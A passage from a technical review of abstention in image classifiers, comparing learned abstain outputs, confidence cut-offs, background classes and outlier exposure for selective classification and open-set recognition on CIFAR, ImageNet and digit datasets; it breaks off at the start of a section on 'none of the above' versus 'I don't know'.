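The pull on the labelled class's logit is t − f_y, compared with 1 − f_y in ordinary cross-entropy. If f_y stays at 0.2 on a hard example, the pull stays at 0.8 in ordinary training. With the abstain output, it falls to 0.28 after ten epochs and 0.10 after twenty, when 70% of the target is on abstaining. Hard and mislabelled examples gradually lose their influence on the class logits, while t stays near 1 for examples the network already gets right.

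On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, Huang and colleagues reported error rates of 0.67% for their method (Self-Adaptive Training), 0.66% for Deep Gamblers, 0.86% for SelectiveNet and 1.05% for a cut-off on an ordinary network's top class probability. Self-Adaptive Training and Deep Gamblers also made fewer errors when they answered everything (6.05% and 6.12%, against 6.79% for the ordinary network). The comparison therefore doesn't show whether these two beat the cut-off at 80% coverage because they were better at choosing what to decline or because they were better at classifying.

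### Discarding the abstain output

To separate the two explanations, Feng and colleagues trained a network with one of the three methods. Then, without changing its weights, they discarded the abstain mechanism and ranked inputs by the top class probability instead. For SelectiveNet, this means ignoring the selection head. For the other two methods, it means dropping the abstain logit and recomputing the softmax over the class logits.

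The table gives their error rates on ImageNet-100, including an ordinary network from their appendix.

| Training method | Error at full coverage | Error at 80% coverage, ranked by abstain mechanism | Error at 80% coverage, ranked by top class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 14.32% | none | 4.99% |
| SelectiveNet | 13.77% | 6.00% | 4.47% |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.49% | 5.21% | 4.52% |
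| Self-Adaptive Training | 13.58% | 5.20% | 4.46% |

The top class probability did better for all three methods at every coverage from 20% to 90%. For Self-Adaptive Training at 80% coverage, it gave about 30 fewer errors on 4,000 answered images. On Food101, a set of food photographs, switching to the top class probability reduced Self-Adaptive Training's error at 80% coverage from 7.99% to 6.57%. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models, the switch made little difference (26.86% to 26.39%).

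SelectiveNet also performed badly at low coverage. The network trained to answer 20% of images was wrong on about half of those it answered, and the one trained to answer 10% was wrong on 99%. Feng and colleagues suspect that such a low target lets the network give almost every training example a negligible weight. Changing the score at test time could not fix these networks, because their prediction heads had not learned the task.

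One exception is CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, where the Deep Gamblers abstain output had an error of 0.30%, compared with 0.43% for the top class probability. That is 21 errors against 30 on 7,000 images, and Feng and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion. They argue that CIFAR-10 has become too easy for comparing these methods, which is also a problem for the older results.

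Feng and colleagues attribute the abstain outputs' poor performance to their extra parameters, which can also fail to generalise. They show images that SelectiveNet's selection head accepted even though the prediction head was wrong and had low confidence, and others that it rejected even though the prediction head was right and had high confidence.

In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the abstain output usually ranked examples less well than the top class probability did. It could still contain extra information, since a weak score can improve a stronger one when the two are combined. Feng and colleagues did not test a combination.

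### Did learning to abstain make a better classifier?

Feng and colleagues attribute the three methods' good results to "a more generalizable classifier". Their main evidence is accuracy at full coverage, where the ordinary network scored 85.68%, SelectiveNet 86.23%, Deep Gamblers 86.51% and Self-Adaptive Training 86.40%. These gaps are small, and each figure comes from only three training runs. The Deep Gamblers runs varied by ±0.52 points, so much of its 0.83-point lead could be luck. SelectiveNet's lead is smaller, but its runs and the ordinary network's each varied by only ±0.14 points.

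Differences in training recipes between laboratories can change results by more than any of these gaps. Salem and colleagues trained SelectiveNet on ImageNet-100 with the same type of network as Feng and colleagues and reached almost the same accuracy at full coverage (86.07%), but their error at 80% coverage was 7.4%, compared with 6.0% for Feng and colleagues.

With a cut-off on its top class probability, the ordinary network had an error of 4.99% at 80% coverage, lower than all three abstain mechanisms used as intended. But when Feng and colleagues ranked inputs by top class probability for the abstention-trained networks too, those networks beat the ordinary one by about half a percentage point, so the training did improve their class scores.

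Higher accuracy explains only part of this benefit. Out of 100 images, the ordinary network gets 14.3 wrong, and declining its 20 least confident answers removes 10.3 of those errors, or 72%. The Self-Adaptive Training network gets 13.6 wrong, and the same procedure removes 74% of them. If it had removed only 72%, the network's error at 80% coverage would have been 4.73% instead of 4.46%. By this rough calculation, about half of the improvement over the ordinary network's 4.99% came from making fewer errors and half from ranking answers better by confidence. Declining answers based on the network's own abstain output removed only 69% of its errors.

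It is also unclear whether abstention caused the higher accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained a separate SelectiveNet for each target coverage, so the one they tested at full coverage had a target of 100%, which allows almost no abstention. Its small lead over the ordinary network may come from having two classification heads, so the lead is poor evidence that learning to abstain helps.

Self-Adaptive Training has a similar problem, because the moving targets can help without an abstain output. Huang and colleagues first designed the method for wrongly labelled data, with no abstain option. In that form, it raised a network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.8% to 77.2% with the original labels, and from 69.5% to 71.5% when they randomised 40% of the labels. To isolate the effect of abstaining, someone would have to train the same network on ImageNet-100 with moving targets but no abstain output.

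Feng and colleagues found another improvement unrelated to abstaining. They added a small penalty on the entropy of the network's outputs, which encourages confident predictions and is common when some training data lack labels. With Self-Adaptive Training, the penalty lowered the error at 80% coverage from 4.46% to 3.90% when they used the top class probability, but only from 5.20% to 5.03% when they used the abstain output.

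Geifman and El-Yaniv looked for a change in the features by comparing t-SNE plots of an ordinary network and a SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10. In the ordinary network, the classes formed fairly separate clusters even among rejected images. In SelectiveNet, the rejected images of different classes were mixed together, mostly in one central cluster. They suggest that the network saves capacity by not separating images that it won't classify. This would be an effect of the abstain option on the features, but it doesn't require a concept of "unknown". As with the Deep Gamblers plots, no experiment tested whether the change improved the results.

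Similarly, for language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent gain from abstention training to models answering questions better.

### Why the ideal optimum predicts the opposite

The success of Feng and colleagues' procedure is surprising, because it should fail on an ideally trained Deep Gamblers network. With a payoff of 2.2 and class probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the ideal class outputs are (0.45, 0, 0), with 0.55 on abstaining. With the same payoff and probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), they are (0.08, 0, 0), with 0.92 on abstaining. If we drop the abstain output and renormalise, the top class has a probability of 1 in both cases, so the class scores can no longer be used to rank the two inputs, even though the abstain output ranks them correctly.

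Self-Adaptive Training has the same problem in the ideal case. Suppose the training set contains five identical images, three labelled A and two labelled B. The best outputs are f_A = 0.6 t_A and f_B = 0.4 t_B, and the remaining probability goes to abstaining. The update rule multiplies t_A by 0.96 and t_B by 0.94 in each epoch. If the network reaches the best outputs every time, the abstain output is about 0.99 after 100 epochs, which is a sensible response to contradictory labels. But the renormalised probability of A has risen to 0.92, when only 60% of the labels are A.

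The networks that Feng and colleagues trained must therefore have been far from these optima, at least in how they ranked inputs. One likely reason is that the methods start with ordinary cross-entropy training, which gives the class logits a useful ranking before the abstain option matters. The payoff may also contribute, since Feng and colleagues note that the gambler's loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy when the payoff is large. In both cases, the class scores would still reflect much of what the network learned under forced choice, and abstention training would mainly reduce the influence of hard examples.

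### Learning a visible cue for bad labels

The strongest evidence that an abstain output can learn something specific comes from data in which some labels are unreliable for a visible reason. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, trained networks on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In their main experiment, they added a smudge to 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. No training example was labeled "abstain", so the network had to learn to abstain on smudged images without being shown which ones to decline.

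Their loss is

loss = (1 − f_abstain) · H + w · log(1 / (1 − f_abstain))

where H is the cross-entropy of the class outputs after renormalising, and w sets the price of abstaining. For a fixed H, the loss is lowest at f_abstain = 1 − w/H if H is above w, and at 0 otherwise. With ten classes and random labels, a network that hasn't memorised the examples can't get H below about 2.3 on average. If w is 1, its best abstain output on those examples is 0.57. On an example with an H of 0.2, it is 0. The abstain logit therefore rises on groups of images that the network keeps getting wrong, and any visible feature shared by such a group can become a cue.

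The network learned the cue. It abstained on most new images with a smudge, and nearly all the images it abstained on had one. Thulasidasan and colleagues also made activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to an output. When the network abstained on a smudged photograph, the smudge dominated the map. When they showed it the same photograph without the smudge, the map highlighted the object and the network classified it correctly. This comparison is better evidence than the map alone because the two images differed only in the smudge.

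They then tried a less obvious cue by randomising the labels of every monkey in the training set. The images showed several kinds of apes and monkeys, so they shared no single identifying mark. The network abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set and on far fewer images of other classes. Its activation maps highlighted the monkeys' features. According to Thulasidasan and colleagues, the network had learned what monkeys look like, much as an ordinary classifier would from clean labels, and the loss had mapped those features to the abstain output.

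An ordinary network trained on the same data spread its answers for monkeys over all ten classes. Many of these answers had a probability above 0.9, and most of the confident ones were wrong. A cut-off on the top class probability will miss such errors. Across the whole test set, though, the abstaining network had a small but consistent advantage over softmax cut-offs. In the smudge experiment, the two networks had similar error rates at matched coverage, but both used softmax cut-offs, so this doesn't directly test how well the abstain output ranks inputs.

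A third experiment compares the networks at different coverages, which makes the advantage of abstaining look larger. Thulasidasan and colleagues blurred 20% of the images and randomised the labels of the blurred training images. The abstaining network was right on about 79% of the images it answered, while the ordinary network was right on 63% of all images. The ordinary network did no better than chance on the blurred images, at 9.8%, which implies that it was right on about 76% of the sharp ones. On roughly matched images, the gap therefore shrinks from 16 points to about 3.

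These experiments show that an abstain output can respond to a learned visual feature, even on inputs where an ordinary network's confidence is high. That fits two predictions of the separate-concept account. However, the true class probabilities also reflect the feature. If labels on smudged images are random, an ideal forced-choice classifier gives every class a probability of 0.1 whenever it detects a smudge, so it declines the image under Chow's rule. The ordinary network's confidence was unreliable on monkeys because the network had not learned the true probabilities. Correct class scores would have contained all the information the abstain output needed.

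The learned cue was also temporary. Like other networks, this one could eventually memorise random labels, and then abstaining no longer reduced its loss. When Thulasidasan and colleagues kept w fixed, abstention dropped steeply at epochs 60 and 120, when they lowered the learning rate, and accuracy on new images also got worse. They argue that with a fixed w and unlimited training, the network ends up abstaining on either every example or none. They therefore increased w gradually and used the epoch with the best validation results. Self-Adaptive Training counters the same problem by reducing the targets of examples before the network memorises them.

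Abstention training can also help train a separate network that never abstains. Thulasidasan and colleagues randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained an abstaining network, and removed the training images whose labels still disagreed with its class outputs. This removed 41% of the images, and only 3% of the remaining labels were wrong. An ordinary network reached 90.7% accuracy when trained on the cleaned set, compared with 85.4% on the full set. Because the class outputs were used to identify bad labels, here too the benefit of abstention training reached the final classifier through the class scores.

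### What limits selective classifiers

More recently, researchers have shifted from inventing abstain outputs to studying what confidence scores miss. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a network's features contain information about its errors that its confidence lacks. They trained image classifiers and, after each epoch, fitted a small second network to predict from the classifier's 512 features whether it was wrong. They compared these predictions with the classifier's confidence.

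On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew during ordinary training, so the features contained a signal about errors that the top class probability did not fully reflect. With Self-Adaptive Training, the advantage stayed near zero. This fits Feng and colleagues' results, since abstention training seems to bring information about errors into the confidence score. But it's also possible that the features never developed the extra signal. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because Rabanser and Papernot plotted how the advantage changed after the first epoch and did not follow individual features. On Stanford Cars, some advantage remained even with Self-Adaptive Training.

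An ensemble that averages the outputs of five ordinary networks did at least as well in this test, leaving almost no advantage on any of the three datasets. It also reduced the shortfall from an ideal ranking more than Self-Adaptive Training did. These networks learned entirely under forced choice, so an abstain option is not necessary for a better ranking of errors.

By contrast, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant to improve calibration, barely changed the shortfall. In principle, it can change how inputs rank by top probability. For example, an input with logits (−2, −3, −3) has a top probability of 0.58, and one with logits (0, −0.1, −3) has a top probability of 0.51. Dividing the logits by 3 changes these to 0.41 and 0.43, which reverses their order. Such reversals require particular patterns among the lower logits, and Rabanser and Papernot found little benefit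 from them in practice. They also found that temperature scaling improved a Gemma language model's calibration on multiple-choice questions but not its ranking of errors.

Other functions of the logits can help much more. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) studied 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, some of which were accurate but had confidence scores that were very poor at identifying errors. They subtract the average logit from each logit, divide by the size of the resulting vector and use the largest value as the confidence. If size means Euclidean length, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) both get a score of 0.71, although their top softmax probabilities are 0.67 and 0.87. The score depends only on the relative pattern of the logits. Cattelan and Silva adjust the definition of size using a small labelled set.

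When top softmax probability was the confidence score, one of the classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had an error rate of at least 5% no matter what share of the images it answered. With the new score, it reached 2% error while answering 55% of images. After this correction, a classifier's performance at selective classification depended almost entirely on its accuracy. So the top softmax probability, which beat the abstain outputs in Feng and colleagues' tests, is not the strongest score available from the class logits.

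There is still a theoretical case for a separate rejector. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recounts a 2016 argument that confidence cut-offs are generally suboptimal. This is compatible with the experiments, because a real classifier's scores can omit information that its features contain. Rabanser and Papernot used a second network to find such information in ordinary classifiers, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong's two-stage method, which trains the rejector after the predictor, beat losses with an extra abstain output. Both approaches start from a classifier trained under forced choice, so the useful extra information was available without an abstain option during training. An abstain output trained alongside the classes seems to be a relatively poor way to extract it.

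These results mostly concern images that resemble the training images and belong to the same classes. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on corrupted photographs, the classifiers fell further short of an ideal ranking as the corruption became more severe. They also fell further short on tissue scans from a hospital that had contributed no training data.

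## What happens to the features when unknown inputs become a training class?

The abstain outputs in the previous section learned only from images that belonged to one of the classes, so they never had to respond to an unknown input, such as a letter K among digits. The direct way to teach that response is to include unknown inputs in training. The network can learn to assign them to a background class or to give the ordinary classes nearly equal probabilities. Both methods add information that class labels don't contain, which can change the network's features. How much the features have to change depends on what the network has already learned from forced choice.

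### Unfamiliar inputs under forced choice

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate forced-choice classifiers were better at spotting unfamiliar classes. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested whether a confidence score could separate images of those classes from images of the others. Across the standard small datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC on this task at 0.95. One might have expected the opposite, because a more accurate classifier could fit its features too tightly to the known classes.

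Part of that correlation probably reflects differences between datasets, since digits are easier than photographs on both measures. Results within one dataset are more informative. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, a better training recipe raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 0.70 to 0.83. But one measure sometimes improved more than the other. Label smoothing, which shifts a little of each training target onto the wrong classes, raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6.

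Vaze and colleagues used the largest logit as their confidence score. Without a bias term, a logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two, so the score reflects feature length. When they trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, all images started with features of similar length. As training went on, the features of known classes grew much longer than those of unknown classes.

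This follows from the training loss. If an image has logits (2, 1, 0), doubling the length of its features changes them to (4, 2, 0). This raises the probability of the first class from 0.67 to 0.87 and lowers that of the second from 0.24 to 0.12, so the loss falls if the first class is correct and rises if the second is. Even without an abstain option, training therefore lengthens the features of images that the network classifies correctly and shortens those of hard images. An image from a new class tends to look like a hard one, so its features stay short.

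According to the "familiarity hypothesis", such a network registers an unfamiliar image only by failing to find the features it knows. A network trained on cars and dogs has detectors for wheels and snouts, and a picture of a teapot activates few of them, so every logit is low. If the hypothesis is right, the score should make a dog behind a fence look unfamiliar, because the fence hides its features, and should miss a teapot next to a dog, because the dog supplies familiar features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that methods based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the pretrained network does not represent well.

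Networks also tend to mistake new classes for known ones, with high confidence, when the two share many features, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". In the ImageNet tests by Vaze and colleagues, the AUROC of the largest logit was 0.79 for unknown classes distant from the known ones and 0.73 for close ones.

### Letters as training unknowns for a digit network

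Dhamija and colleagues tested whether training on unknown inputs could strengthen the signal in feature length. They used their digit network, which has two features, so each image can be plotted as a point on a plane. They trained the network in four ways and tested each version on the unseen Devanagari characters.

The first network learned the ten digits with an ordinary softmax. The second also learned an eleventh "background" class of handwritten Latin letters. The background class resembles the fixed "none of the above" node of Matan and colleagues, except that the network computes its logit from the input.

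The third network had only ten outputs and used what Dhamija and colleagues call the entropic open-set loss. For a digit, this is the usual cross-entropy. For a letter, it is

loss = −(1/10) Σ log f_j

where the sum runs over the ten digit outputs. The loss is lowest when every digit has a probability of 0.1. The fourth network used the "objectosphere" loss, which adds a term for the length of the feature vector F:

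for a digit: λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
for a letter: λ · ‖F‖²

The first term penalises digits whose features are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and the second penalises any length at all for letters.

In the ordinary network, many of the Devanagari characters landed among the digits. In the background-class network, most of them fell in the region for letters. But many lay near the origin, where they overlapped with some digits, and many others lay far from it among the digit classes next to the letters, where the network gave them high digit probabilities. The objectosphere network pulled the characters towards the origin and pushed the digits away from it, which separated the two groups much more clearly.

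The table gives average feature lengths and the share of digits that each network classified correctly with a score above the cut-off. At this cut-off, 1% of the Devanagari characters (about 100) pass as digits.

| Training | Feature length, digits | Feature length, Devanagari | Digits accepted and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only, softmax | 94.9 | 32.3 | 8% |
| Letters as background class | not given | not given | 75% |
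| Entropic open-set loss | 50.1 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Objectosphere loss | 76.8 | 2.2 | 97% |

The ordinary network already gave Devanagari characters features a third as long as those of digits. This difference hardly showed in its softmax scores, because the Devanagari features were still long enough to push the top probability close to 1. The average entropy of its outputs on Devanagari was 0.32, compared with 2.30 for equal probabilities across ten digits. Training with the entropic loss raised the average to 1.98. Some of that improvement may come from making the existing difference show up in the softmax scores, rather than from a new ability to tell the scripts apart. The comparison can't show how much, because Dhamija and colleagues scored the ordinary network by its top probability and not by feature length.

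The size of the advantage also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off lets through 10% of the Devanagari characters, the ordinary network accepts and correctly classifies 90% of the digits, the background-class network 93%, and the other two 98%.

### Why the features shrink to zero

The entropic loss is computed only from the outputs, yet it reduced the length of the feature vectors for unknown inputs from 32.3 to 1.5. Dhamija and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Suppose the last layer has no bias terms, so that each logit is the product of a weight vector and the features, l_c = W_c · F. If F is the zero vector, every logit is 0 and every class has the same probability. Equal probabilities minimize the loss for a training unknown, so the network can reach the minimum by producing a zero feature vector for that input.

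A zero feature vector gives equal class probabilities only if the biases are equal. With three classes and biases of 1, 0 and 0, it gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The network would need nonzero features that cancel the biases to make the probabilities equal.

The loss is at its minimum whenever all the logits are equal, which can happen even when the feature vector is long. In the digit network, the ten weight vectors point in different directions on a plane, so generally only the zero vector has equal products with all of them. But in a network with 1,024 features and ten classes, equal logits impose only nine conditions, so the features can vary freely in at least 1,015 dimensions. The objectosphere loss removes this freedom by penalising the length of the feature vector directly.

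Dhamija and colleagues also trained a larger network, a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as training unknowns and the other half as test unknowns. At a false positive rate of 1%, the ordinary network accepted and correctly classified 23% of the known images, compared with 34% with a background class, 35% with the entropic loss and 36% with the objectosphere loss. The three methods that trained on unknowns therefore performed nearly the same, whereas they had differed widely in the digit experiment.

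With house numbers as the test unknowns, the ordinary network reached 46%, the background class 48%, the entropic loss 43%, and the objectosphere loss 51%. Multiplying the objectosphere network's softmax score by its feature length gave the best results on both test sets, with 55% on house numbers and 43% on the other set. Feature length therefore held information about unfamiliarity that the softmax score did not fully reflect, even after training designed to make it do so.

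The choice of training unknowns also determined what the networks learned to reject. When Dhamija and colleagues trained the digit network with letters as unknowns, it also became robust to CIFAR photographs, but training it with the photographs did not make it robust to letters. Photographs differ from digits in so many ways that a network can separate them without learning precise digit shapes. Letters are made of the same strokes as digits, so rejecting them takes finer features, which also exclude photographs.

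### What a background class estimates

The output that a background class should ideally learn follows from a simple count. Suppose a share s of the training examples are unknowns, with density q(x), and the rest are known examples with density p(x). Near an input x, the amount of training data labelled "background" is proportional to s q(x), and the amount with an ordinary label is proportional to (1 − s) p(x). Cross-entropy is lowest when each output equals the share of its label among the examples at that input, so the ideal background output is

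u(x) = s q(x) / (s q(x) + (1 − s) p(x))

and the ideal output for class y is (1 − u) times p_y, the probability of that class among known inputs.

Suppose half the training examples are digits and half are letters, which form the background class. A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 might be 100 times as common among the digits as among the letters. Its background output is then 1/101, or about 0.01, and the outputs for 4 and 9 are about 0.495 each. For a K that is 100 times as common among the letters, the background output is 0.99. The background output therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how ambiguous it is. Answering the scrawl is risky because it could be either digit, but only the class outputs show that risk.

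Changing the share of letters in the training data changes the background outputs but not their ranking, which depends only on q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the two densities. With nine letters for every digit, the background output rises to 0.08 for the scrawl and 0.999 for the K.

This ratio makes the background class different from the abstain outputs of Chow's problem or the gambler's loss, whose ideal values depend only on the class probabilities. A forced-choice classifier can be perfect without computing q(x)/p(x), which can't be calculated from p_y. A background class can therefore require features that forced choice does not, which gives the separate-concept account a theoretical basis here. However, those features distinguish the known examples from one particular collection of other examples, not from unknown inputs in general.

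The training data hardly constrain the background output where both densities are close to zero, as they are for a Devanagari character. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends training on unknowns that cover the whole space of possible inputs.

They also show what happens when the unknowns are uniform random noise, which is a poor choice. Because q(x) is then constant, the ideal background output ranks inputs by p(x) alone, exactly as a perfect model of the density of known inputs would. Density models often do badly at detecting unfamiliar images, and the equivalence suggests why, since learning to tell cats from random noise teaches a network little about telling cats from dogs.

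### Three ways to read the same quantity

Outlier exposure, a popular method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to all its classes on a large, varied set of images that belong to none of them. Its loss is Dhamija and colleagues' entropic loss with an adjustable weight on the unknowns. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that outlier exposure and background modelling share one idea, which separate fields each treated as new.

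Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out how close the methods are by deriving their ideal outputs. If the weight on the unknowns matches their share of the data, outlier exposure gives class y an ideal output of

f_y = (1 − u) p_y + u/K

where K is the number of classes and u is the ideal background output from before. The network mixes the true class probabilities with equal ones, in proportion to how unfamiliar the input is. That leaves three scores for deciding which inputs to accept:

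- 1 − u, from the background output alone
- (1 − u) p_max, from the top class output of a background-class network
- (1 − u) p_max + u/K, from the top class output under outlier exposure

A separate yes-or-no detector trained to tell known images from unknown ones also learns 1 − u. The method of Liu, Owens and colleagues does too when it fine-tunes the pooled evidence L on outside images, because the ideal L is then an increasing function of 1 − u.

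The scores can rank inputs differently. The scrawl has u = 0.01 and p_max = 0.5, while a lowercase l that looks much like a 1 has u = 0.4 and p_max = 1. The first score is 0.99 for the scrawl and 0.6 for the l, so a cut-off on it rejects the l first. The second score is 0.495 and 0.6 respectively, and the third is 0.496 and 0.64, so both reject the scrawl first. The first score, which uses only the background output, is best if the only aim is to detect unknowns drawn from the training collection, while the other two also take account of ambiguity.

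Outlier exposure cannot always distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. With two classes, the ideal output is (0.5, 0.5) both for a known input that is equally likely to be either class and for a completely unfamiliar input. A network with a background class ideally outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the ambiguous input and (0, 0, 1) for the unfamiliar one.

### Where the improvement appears

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods in practice by training networks with the same architecture and schedule on CIFAR-10, using the photograph collection OpenImages as training unknowns. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the cut-off accepted 95% of the familiar ones. The average covers seven test sets that the networks had not seen.

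| Training and score | Average | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, top class probability | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Background class, background output | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Background class, top class probability | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| Outlier exposure, top class probability | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% |

Training on unknowns greatly reduced the average, whichever method scored the images. But on CIFAR-100, whose images look similar to CIFAR-10's but belong to different classes, the background output did worse than the ordinary network's confidence. It let through only 0.05% of new images from OpenImages itself. Both results are consistent with the formula, because the output has to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages and can use any difference between them, including differences in photographic style, which would not help with CIFAR-100.

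When Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the known set, the order of the two background-class scores reversed: the background output averaged 31.1% and the top class probability averaged 33.3%. The background output again did worse than the ordinary network on the sister dataset, CIFAR-10, letting through 94% of images compared with 81%. Over all five combinations of known and unknown data that they tried, the two scores averaged 19.3% and 19.6%, outlier exposure averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary network averaged 60.8%.

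The abstain output therefore has no consistent advantage over the class outputs of its own network, and Feng and colleagues found something similar for selective classification. But here the class outputs themselves improved greatly. In a background-class network, this could happen without any change in the features, because a high background output automatically lowers the class probabilities.

Another experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues rules out that explanation. They gave a network a yes-or-no detector for unknowns and a separate softmax for the classes. The two shared only their features. They had separate outputs and losses, and the class loss included no training unknowns. Yet on CIFAR-10, using the top class probability to reject unfamiliar images missed 29.3% of them on average with this network, compared with 53.0% with an ordinary one. Learning to detect unknowns had changed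 the shared features in a way that altered the class outputs.

That change did not always help. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the average barely moved, from 67.6% to 67.2%, but the share of classroom photographs that passed fell from 78% to 5%, and the share of uniform noise images that passed rose from 23% to 98%. The class softmax had not been trained on noise, but the detector rejected all of it, so the network as a whole still handled noise correctly.

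Sharing features with the classifier also helped the detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector let through 23.5% of unfamiliar images when it had a separate network and 19.6% when it shared features. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was small, from 32.5% to 31.9%. Features that distinguish cats from trucks seem to help the detector recognise images that are neither. Sharing raised classification accuracy only slightly, from 95.2% to 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 77.4% on CIFAR-100.

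### When the unknowns resemble the known classes

Results on small datasets have not carried over reliably to large ones. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019), Roady, Hayes and colleagues ran tests on ImageNet and a large set of scene photographs. They concluded that a suitable background class can help, but that finding one is impractical at this scale. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), Wang, Vaze and Han found that outlier exposure was the best method on standard benchmarks but did poorly on larger ones, where scores sensitive to the length of the feature vector did consistently well.

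A November 2026 comparison in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem comes from the loss as well as the data. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch using three divisions of ImageNet into known classes, training unknowns and test unknowns. The three groups were easy to tell apart in the first division and much more alike in the other two. The main measure was the area under the curve of correct classification rate against false positive rate, the two quantities Dhamija and colleagues used.

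On small CIFAR tasks, every method that used training unknowns beat ordinary training, by up to 5.9 points. On the two harder ImageNet divisions, outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss fell below ordinary training with most of the scores tested. The background class did not, although it used the same images. Wang and colleagues had attributed outlier exposure's poor results to how the known, training-unknown and test-unknown classes relate to one another, but that can't be the whole explanation if another loss works on the same data.

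Outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss pull the features of unknowns towards zero. If some unknowns look like a known class, the features of that class are pulled towards zero too, and start to overlap with those of unknowns and of other known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this failure "magnitude collapse". No score applied afterwards can separate images whose features have become the same.

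The ideal outputs show why the two losses affect the features so differently. A handwritten 1 that could equally well be a lowercase l has u = 0.5. Under outlier exposure, its ideal outputs are 0.55 for the digit 1 and 0.05 for each of the other nine digits. The logit for 1 needs to exceed the others by only log(0.55/0.05), or 2.4, and short features can produce that gap. In a background-class network, the ideal outputs are 0.5 for 1, 0.5 for background and close to zero for the other nine digits. The logits for those nine digits must still be far below the logits for 1 and background, so the features have to stay long.

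The same applies to unknowns that resemble nothing in particular. With ten other classes, the background class gets a probability above 0.99 if its logit exceeds each of the others by log 99 + log 10, or 6.9. Since weight decay keeps the weights small, most of this gap has to come from long features, whereas outlier exposure trains toward a gap of zero.

Van den Bergh and colleagues reproduced the collapse on a small scale, with handwritten digits as known classes and the letters a to m as training unknowns. These letters include i and l, which resemble 1, and g, which can resemble 9. Under outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss, the correct classification rate for 1 ranged from 58% to 89%, depending on the loss and the score. It was 94% to 97% for 9 and above 96% for all the other digits. Methods that do not alter feature length, including the background class, had rates between 84%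 and 98%, spread evenly over the digits.

On the hardest ImageNet division, a known class's average feature length explained up to 38% of the variation between classes in correct classification rate for these two losses. An overall detection score can hide this damage, because the two losses still separated known from unknown images well when scored by top class probability, even though most of the harm fell on a few known classes. Dhamija and colleagues had found that training unknowns similar to the known classes transfer best, so the unknowns that most help a model detect unfamiliar inputs also put known classes at risk.

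The best results came from combining a background class with a score that uses feature length. One such score, PostMax, divides the logits by the length of the features and compares the largest result with those of correctly classified training images. It raised the background-class network's result by 8.3 points on the hardest division and lowered the objectosphere network's by 1.2. PostMax's designers had found that unfamiliar images have longer features than familiar ones in large-scale data, the reverse of what Dhamija and colleagues saw with digits. Feature length may be informative in both settings, even if unfamiliar images have longer features in one and shorter features in the other.

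These scores ignore the background output. Van den Bergh and colleagues leave it out because they conclude that it adds no new information, since a low value does not make any known class likely and a high value already lowers every class probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results show that this conclusion is too strong, because the background output was the better score on house numbers and, on average, with CIFAR-100 as the known set. Still, training with the background class improved the network even when its output was not used at test time, as long as the score came from the features and class logits that the background class had helped to train.

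Van den Bergh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a Swin-B transformer, a different type of network, on the middle division. Combining the background class with a length-sensitive score again worked best, although every method did worse than with ResNet-50.

They also measured how the background class affected feature length in the ImageNet networks. Unknown images still had shorter features than known ones, much as in an ordinary forced-choice network, with a slightly larger difference on the hardest division. This happened even though the loss does not reward short features for unknowns, and giving the background output a high probability requires long ones. A background class therefore seems to leave the existing familiarity signal largely in place, and any effect it adds is more likely to be in the direction of the features than in their length.

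## Is "none of the above" the same as "I don't know"?

In a multiple-choice test, the closest thing to a background class is the option "none of the above". Choosing it is a definite claim that all the other options are wrong, and a model can be both correct and confident in making that claim. Discussions of abstention often group it with "I don't know", which is a claim about the answerer's own knowledge. A third response, "insufficient evidence", is a claim that the input lacks something the answer depends on.

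### One question, three ways to decline

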